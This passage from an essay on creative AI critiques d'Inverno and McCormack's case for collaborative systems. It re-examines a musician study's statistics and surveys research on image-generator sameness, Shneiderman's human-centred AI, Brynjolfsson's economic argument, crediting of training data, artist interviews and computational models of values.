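The team also tried communication in the other direction. A wristband measured changes in the musician's skin conductance, which researchers often use as a sign of emotion and effort, and sent them to the program as high, medium or low. The readings did not improve the network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options left at each step, which was 6.70 with them and 6.68 without (lower is better). They also made no discernible difference to the musicians' experience, probably because arm movements disturbed the signal.

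Seven experienced improvisers each played four three-minute sessions, making 28 trials. Each musician had one session with a truthful face, one with a face that showed the opposite of the real confidence, and two with a blank face. After each session they filled in a questionnaire on flow, the state of complete absorption in an activity. The team averaged three of its nine items, on control, intrinsic enjoyment and the balance between challenge and skill, to give these scores out of 5:

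| Musician | Truthful | Blank | Deceptive | Truthful minus deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 4.17 | 4.33 | −0.66 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 2.83 | 4.00 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

McCormack and colleagues reported that the difference between the truthful and deceptive faces was significant at the 99% level. The scores they published do not support this. The paired t-test, which they said they used, divides the mean difference by its standard error. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.81, so:

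t = 0.43 / (0.81 / √7) ≈ 1.4

With seven musicians, t would have to exceed about 2.45 to be significant even at the 95% level. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.32 to 1.18, includes zero. More than half of the net difference comes from musician 7. The comparisons with the blank face aren't significant either.

The published interval, from 0.03 to 0.83, is narrower and doesn't fit the 99% claim, because a 99% interval around the same mean would include zero. The team may have used a unit of analysis other than the seven musicians, but the paper doesn't make this clear. The team also appears to have swapped the mean differences for the two comparisons with the blank face.

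Comparing the truthful face with the blank one is the more useful test of whether seeing the machine's confidence helps, and the average gain there was only 0.26 points. Even a significant difference between the truthful and deceptive faces would not show that seeing it helps, because a misleading face might put musicians off.

McCormack and colleagues then tested whether listeners could hear a difference. One of the team, a professional saxophonist, recorded with the drummer without knowing which kind of face was on the screen. The team played online listeners three pairs of one-minute clips, each with one clip from a truthful session and one from a deceptive session, and kept the answers of 96 of the 100 participants. Across the three pairs, 44%, 67% and 57% of them found the truthful clip more interesting, and 51%, 65% and 60% found it better balanced between drums and saxophone.

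The published totals are 53% for interest and 55% for balance, and the team reported the balance result as significant. But the three results average 56% for interest and 59% for balance, and the totals should match those averages if the same 96 people judged every pair. The preference may be somewhat stronger than the team reported. Still, the evidence comes from six clips by one player, and the team limited its claim to those examples.

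None of the seven musicians played alone or with a human drummer for comparison. The experiment tested one way to improve a collaborative system, so it couldn't show whether playing with the system improves a musician's work.

### Satisfied users and better art

Broader evidence supports d'Inverno and McCormack's view of what artists want. Singh and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 on systems that contribute actively to artistic work, all of which included some evaluation. Systems that gave users a lot of control increased their satisfaction, trust and sense of owning the result. Systems that acted on their own initiative could deepen the collaboration if they adapted to the user and the situation.

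However, people can be satisfied with a partner that doesn't improve their work. To test for improvement, researchers need to compare the pair with the artist alone and with the machine alone. *Extended Creativity* cites a 2024 systematic review in which Vaccaro and colleagues report that the results of human–AI collaboration vary between domains and are most promising in open-ended, creative work. But promising results for a type of task don't establish that the pair outperforms both the artist alone and the machine alone.

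The machine alone was hardly a serious competitor in 2015, but it is now, given how well AI pictures do in blind comparisons. Some artists may make a generator's output worse by intervening. D'Inverno and McCormack could accept this and keep their position, because they also want collaboration to develop the artist. That benefit would take months or years to appear, so three-minute sessions with a drummer can't show it.

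### Lethargy and sameness

D'Inverno and McCormack warn that handing creative work to a machine encourages "a creative lethargy" in its users and makes the results more alike. They present this as a criticism of heroic AI, but their examples are smile detection in cameras, retro photo filters and content-aware filters. These are tools that people use for their own purposes, and they have no artistic motivation of their own. If such tools cause lethargy and sameness, collaborative AI could too.

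They could reply that a photo filter only supports its user, whereas collaborative AI should also challenge and provoke. That distinction is fair, but it makes the danger depend far less on a tool's autonomy than on how much the tool leaves its user to do. A musician using the looper has to play constantly, but a program that offered a composer four finished endings might encourage lethargy even though the composer made the final choice.

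Among these studies, the best evidence on sameness comes from McCormack's own later work on image generators. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.6 million prompts for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney from 2022 and 2023. Much of the wording concerned surface qualities. In the 2023 prompts, resolution, realism, mood, detail and lighting accounted for roughly a third of the descriptive phrases. The team also used a captioning program to describe 536,014 images that users had liked enough to enlarge, and 22% of the captions mentioned a woman. McCormack and colleagues concluded that most users want "more of the same".

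Some of their figures, however, suggest more variety. The most common phrase in the 2022 Stable Diffusion prompts, "highly detailed", made up 11.2% of the total, compared with 2.8% for "white background", the most common in the 2023 Midjourney prompts. The range of styles also grew as more people joined. Phrases such as "trending on artstation", which refers to a portfolio site for commercial artists, had been popular partly because early guides recommended them, and they became less common once users of newer models no longer needed them.

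The study also has no comparison group of images made without AI. Portraits of young women and fantasy scenes were popular long before image generators, so the figures can't show how much of the sameness AI caused. Many users were making colouring books or Christmas pictures, for which originality may not have mattered much. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) links formulaic prompts more directly to uniform images, but reports that the same formulas help people get consistent, high-quality results, so users may be accepting some sameness in exchange for reliability.

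### Are prompted image generators collaborators?

Image generators have brought AI to far more people than the looper did, and they look collaborative because they leave the choice of subject to the user. In *Is Writing Prompts Really Making Art?*, McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and colleagues (2023) questioned the claim that image generators bring art to anyone who can type, citing the limits of describing images in words, the data used to train the systems, and the lack of materials and a body. They also asked whether prompting could be a new artistic medium.

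Artists have confirmed the problem with words. In *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works* (2022), an abstract painter said that he finds what he wants by painting and doesn't plan in text. "The delicate feeling will volatilize while translating it", he said. An artist who wants something entirely new may also have no word for it yet. These artists were using early generators, and developers have since begun to address the limits of text.

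Some of the artists in *The Prompt Artists* (2023) regard the prompt itself as art and set themselves constraints, such as making it as short as possible. One suggested that the work might be the whole exploration of a concept rather than any single image. Prompting seems to be a medium for these artists, but some media, such as oil paint, are not collaborators.

A collaborator in d'Inverno and McCormack's sense should also provoke, which conflicts with the demand for control. *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI* (2024), a study of artists who use image generators, recommends giving priority to the machine's agency when the aim is to find ideas, because greater control makes a model less helpful for finding them. Singh and colleagues found that control makes users more satisfied. Both can be true, since an artist who knows exactly what to make wants a system that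 follows instructions, while one who is looking for an idea may be better off with a system that doesn't follow them exactly.

Most image generators are designed for the first kind of artist. Typing a prompt and accepting or rejecting the picture resembles the exchanges that McCormack and colleagues compared in 2020 to ordering from an online shop. The same generator can become part of a collaboration when its mistakes lead an artist to change direction. The illustrator Ruan Jia, whose name was among the ten used most often in early Stable Diffusion prompts, has suggested that teams of artists use such systems for brainstorming, with people still arguing about which ideas are good.

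## How the argument bears on human-centred AI

Advocates of human-centred AI judge AI by how far it extends people's abilities and leaves them in control. D'Inverno and McCormack wanted something close to this for artists, though they don't use the term in their 2015 paper. The best-known advocates have written mostly about cars, medical devices and jobs, so the resemblance probably comes more from shared concerns than from influence.

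D'Inverno and McCormack come closest to human-centred AI when they discuss how researchers should choose their problems. They describe their proposal as a kind of "participatory design of AI research", in which artists' needs and desires help set the direction. In ordinary participatory design, the people who will use a product help design it. They extend this to a whole research field, but they don't say which artists should take part or what to do when artists disagree.

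D'Inverno and McCormack could partly rely on their own experience because both are artists, but most AI laboratories would have to bring artists in. At an October 2025 seminar, which Dingler, Giaccardi and colleagues describe in *Augmenting Human Creativity with AI*, the design researcher Maria Luce Lupetti called participation a site of both empowerment and exploitation. Artists who test a company's software may influence it, or they may just give the company free labour and data.

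D'Inverno and McCormack were also uneasy about how AI used data. They observed that its biggest recent successes had come from "big data" and deep learning, largely in the service of companies and governments. These systems, they wrote, treat people as "data points clustered on a landscape". They considered this approach better suited to prediction and marketing than to supporting creative work. That distinction no longer holds, because developers now use the same approach to build image and music generators, with artists' work as the data.

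### Automation and control as separate axes

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman developed one of the main accounts of human-centred AI. Engineers had long used a ten-level scale of automation dating from 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human, so on this scale more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argued that good design can often achieve high levels of both.

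He illustrates the four combinations with devices that give patients pain relief:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | A machine chooses the doses from sensor data | The patient asks for more, and the machine uses sensors and machine learning to set a safe dose |
| **Low automation** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The patient squeezes a trigger, with simple limits to prevent an overdose |

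Shneiderman usually prefers to combine high human control with high automation, but not always. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to master it themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview, likewise stresses context and warns of separate risks from too much automation and too much human control.

Shneiderman's two axes, automation and human control, make a simple split between heroic and collaborative AI harder to defend, though he wasn't writing about that distinction. The amount a machine does is a poor guide to how much control its user has. AARON automated every mark in a picture, yet Cohen had a great deal of control because he wrote the rules and chose among the results. The Reflexive Looper automates a whole backing band while the guitarist steers it by playing.

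The two accounts conflict most directly over cameras, whose automatic features d'Inverno and McCormack blame for creative lethargy. Shneiderman presents the phone camera as a success because it handles focus and exposure while the user frames the picture, adjusts it and chooses any filters. Both could be right about the same phone, since Shneiderman is mainly interested in whether people get the picture they want, while d'Inverno and McCormack also care whether they develop as photographers.

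Shneiderman's framework also provides an argument against heroic AI that d'Inverno and McCormack didn't make. An autonomous artist would combine high automation with low human control. Shneiderman considers that combination appropriate mainly for tasks that are well understood or need rapid action, and painting is not one of them.

However, Shneiderman also rejects the language of collaboration. He writes that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and that successful designs are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. A completely predictable system could hardly provoke an artist. The two views are easier to reconcile if the controls are predictable but the material isn't. A guitarist can know exactly how to silence the looper without knowing which phrase it will play next. It is harder to reconcile Shneiderman's view with McCormack and d'Inverno's later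 work, which took a good human teammate as the model for creative AI.

### Brynjolfsson's economic argument

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in *The Turing Trap* (2022), also argued against making the imitation of people the main goal of AI. A machine that does what a worker already does can replace that worker. If this happens widely, workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to whoever owns the machines. The trap is that people without economic power can then do little to change this. If machines instead help workers do something new, the workers remain indispensable and can claim a share of what the machines produce.

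Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is an unambitious goal. He imagines an inventor who automates every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have plenty of pottery, tunics and leisure, but no modern medicine, because most progress since then has come from doing things nobody could do before. He accepts some automation but thinks businesses have too much incentive to pursue it, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

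Like Brynjolfsson, d'Inverno and McCormack want machines that make new kinds of activity possible, in their case artistic activity. But Brynjolfsson's argument depends on wages, power and output, and would apply equally to accountants. If governments gave displaced illustrators a generous income, much of his objection to replacing them would disappear, but d'Inverno and McCormack would still say that audiences care about an artist's choice to make a work.

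The economic argument also covers a problem that d'Inverno and McCormack's argument misses. A program that let one illustrator do the work of ten could be an excellent collaborator for that illustrator and still put the other nine out of work. D'Inverno and McCormack say little about livelihoods, though they doubt that automation brings the promised free time, noting that average working hours in developed countries had barely changed in fifty years.

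### The people behind the machine

Calling a machine a collaborator can hide the people who made it. In *Machinic Surrogates*, Bidgoli, Kang and Cardoso Llach (2019) argue that artists who truly collaborate form a shared identity, and that the only identity software can contribute comes from its makers. They call such software a "machinic surrogate", because an artist who uses it works indirectly with the people who built it. One of their examples is DeepCloud, which generates shapes for objects such as chairs and cars. Users adjust the shapes with sliders and knobs, but the developers' choice of network and training data limits what users can make.

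Their best example is *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*. Obvious signed it with a formula from the algorithm, as though the algorithm were the artist. Bidgoli and colleagues trace the work back to several people. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues invented generative adversarial networks, Soumith Chintala wrote an implementation of one version, and a young developer, Robbie Barrat, adapted it for art. Obvious also used portraits made by other people for training.

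Bidgoli and colleagues' objection to talk of co-creation in general also applies to the 2015 paper. D'Inverno and McCormack call the programmer the real hero of heroic AI, yet they don't ask whose work goes into collaborative AI. The omission matters little for the looper, since the musician supplies all the sound. It matters more for their own AI drummer, which learned from other musicians' playing, and most for image generators, whose developers used many artists' copyrighted pictures.

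Press coverage tends to hide this work too. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (Caramiaux, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) analysed 19 product descriptions and 188 articles from 19 sources. Journalists and technology companies were the main voices, and they favoured automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration and the finished product over the process. For instance, *Cosmopolitan* announced in 2022 that its AI-generated cover "only took 20 seconds to make", which leaves out the labour of everyone who built the system or made its training data.

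Crediting all these people would be difficult. One group at the 2025 seminar discussed tracing AI output to its sources and concluded that tracking the origin of every text would be impossible. But developers could still name the main contributors and disclose the training data.

### Two studies of artists

For *Navigating the automation of the arts* (2026), Frątczak, Ochu and colleagues interviewed ten artists, three curators and an arts organiser in the UK between summer 2022 and summer 2023. Ten of the 14 also joined focus groups to discuss the early findings. Most had no interest in automating their whole practice and preferred to use machine learning for particular tasks. An artist whom the researchers call Sam described it as "a tool in the toolbox". Sam dismissed Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that its promoters present as an artist, as "an absolute sham" and said that Harold Cohen had done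 far better work in the 1980s.

These views closely match d'Inverno and McCormack's, but Frątczak and colleagues link them to Shneiderman and don't cite the 2015 paper. They also found considerable ambivalence. A program can evidently be both a stimulating partner and an economic threat to the same person. The artist Nathan could happily spend hours with Midjourney, but only by detaching "from any notion that it's your career", and he reported feeling curious, threatened and resentful.

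The researchers recruited participants through AI arts programmes and their own networks, and most participants relied on public funding or their own money. Commercial illustrators with tight deadlines might be keener on automation.

For *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution* (2026), Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues interviewed 30 artists who had made work with or about machine learning before 2020. They identified 124 candidates through online galleries, contacted 70 and conducted 29 interviews, one of them with a duo. Almost all took place in late 2024. The interviews were open-ended, so the counts show how many artists raised a point, not how many would have agreed with it.

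In 11 interviews, artists described a change from the glitchy, abstract images of early models to realistic and often predictable ones. Artists in seven interviews said company platforms had made it harder to alter models for their own purposes. But artists in eight found chatbots useful for reducing technical work.

The study also provides some evidence on d'Inverno and McCormack's doubt that artists want autonomous machines. Two artists were interested in AI agents that act on their own, and one had always wanted "machines that start doing their own research on the internet". Such an agent could still work towards the artist's goals, but with more independence than d'Inverno and McCormack thought artists would welcome. Two others were considering giving up machine learning because of the harm they thought it did.

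D'Inverno and McCormack had hoped audiences would become interested in how artists work with machines. In three interviews, artists said that public familiarity with AI had helped them explain their work, but in six they said it had led to misunderstanding or suspicion. A poet who writes programs to produce poems complained that people now assume the poems come from a request to ChatGPT.

### Can a company's model serve an artist's goals?

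In SMART terms, a company's model can be an artist's agent, just as a brush can. An online image generator can make the picture an artist wants while earning money and collecting data for its owner. This becomes a problem when the owner's goals conflict with the artist's.

D'Inverno and McCormack held that each edit of AARON's code created a new agent. If so, a company that updates its model gives artists a different agent, whether or not they want one. One artist told Sanchez and colleagues that with a model on a personal machine, "I can misuse this model, I can hack this model".

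In *Ghosts*, Terence Broad retrained Stable Diffusion, which users can download, to suppress its ability to generate human bodies. The altered model still produced traces of famous fashion models such as Kate Moss. Someone who could only type prompts into a website could not have made this work.

Having a copy of a model doesn't settle who should have controlled its training data. In four interviews, artists considered large models unavoidably unethical because of how developers gather the data. Artists in three others held the model's users responsible, and artists in another three put creative freedom ahead of such concerns.

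Some artists avoid the problem by making their own datasets. Eva, a musician in the UK study, did so to know exactly which sounds had gone into the model and to make sense of its output. For *The Call* (2024), Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded community choirs across the UK and experimented with a data trust, which shares power between the singers and the people who use the resulting models. This is closer to participatory design than asking artists to test a finished product.

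But artists can rarely afford to train anything as capable as a large commercial model, so they may have to choose between control and capability. Participants in the 2025 seminar favoured smaller, more personal systems. Their support is not entirely independent evidence, because Baptiste Caramiaux gave a keynote there on artists' loss of agency and also co-wrote the press analysis and the study of 30 artists.

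A company's model can serve an artist well for a single picture, but it is a poor basis for a practice like Cohen's, which depended on decades of rewriting the program.

### Representing what people value

D'Inverno has since worked on how computers could represent people's values. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a general model based on research in social psychology. The model arranges values in a hierarchy, with abstract values branching into more concrete ones. The lowest level consists of properties that a program can check, which Osman describes as defining how to interpret and assess a value. The model also records how important each value is and lets its meaning depend on context.

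For a jazz band, for instance, fairness might include sharing the spotlight, which might in turn be defined as every player taking a solo. A program could check a recording to see whether every player did, and combine the result with other properties to estimate how well the performance reflected fairness.

Osman and d'Inverno were writing about AI in general, but their question complements the one from 2015. A machine can leave all the artistic motivations to the artist, as d'Inverno and McCormack required, without representing them. But if a program had a model of a composer's values that included sparseness, it could flag a crowded arrangement as conflicting with those values. That objection would carry more weight than one a designer had programmed in.

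Like the AI teammate that McCormack and colleagues imagined in 2020, such a program might generate new goals. These goals would come from the composer's values, but might not be ones the composer chose or even foresaw.

The program would also need to find out what the artist values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer this from behaviour. They give each value its own reward, R₁ to Rₙ, and represent a person's priorities as weights, w₁ to wₙ:

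R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

The program looks for rewards and weights that would explain the person's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. They started with a list of relevant values, which is harder to write for a painting than for a journey. Behaviour can also have several explanations, since a painter who keeps using grey may value restraint or may have run out of other colours.

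Even an accurate model of an artist's values could go out of date. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises research that treats values as static or singular, and calls for systems that adapt as values change. This matters especially in art because artists often discover what they value while making the work. In 2010, after decades of work towards an autonomous AARON, Cohen began finishing its pictures by hand. A program that had learned his priorities from those decades might have kept pursuing autonomy.
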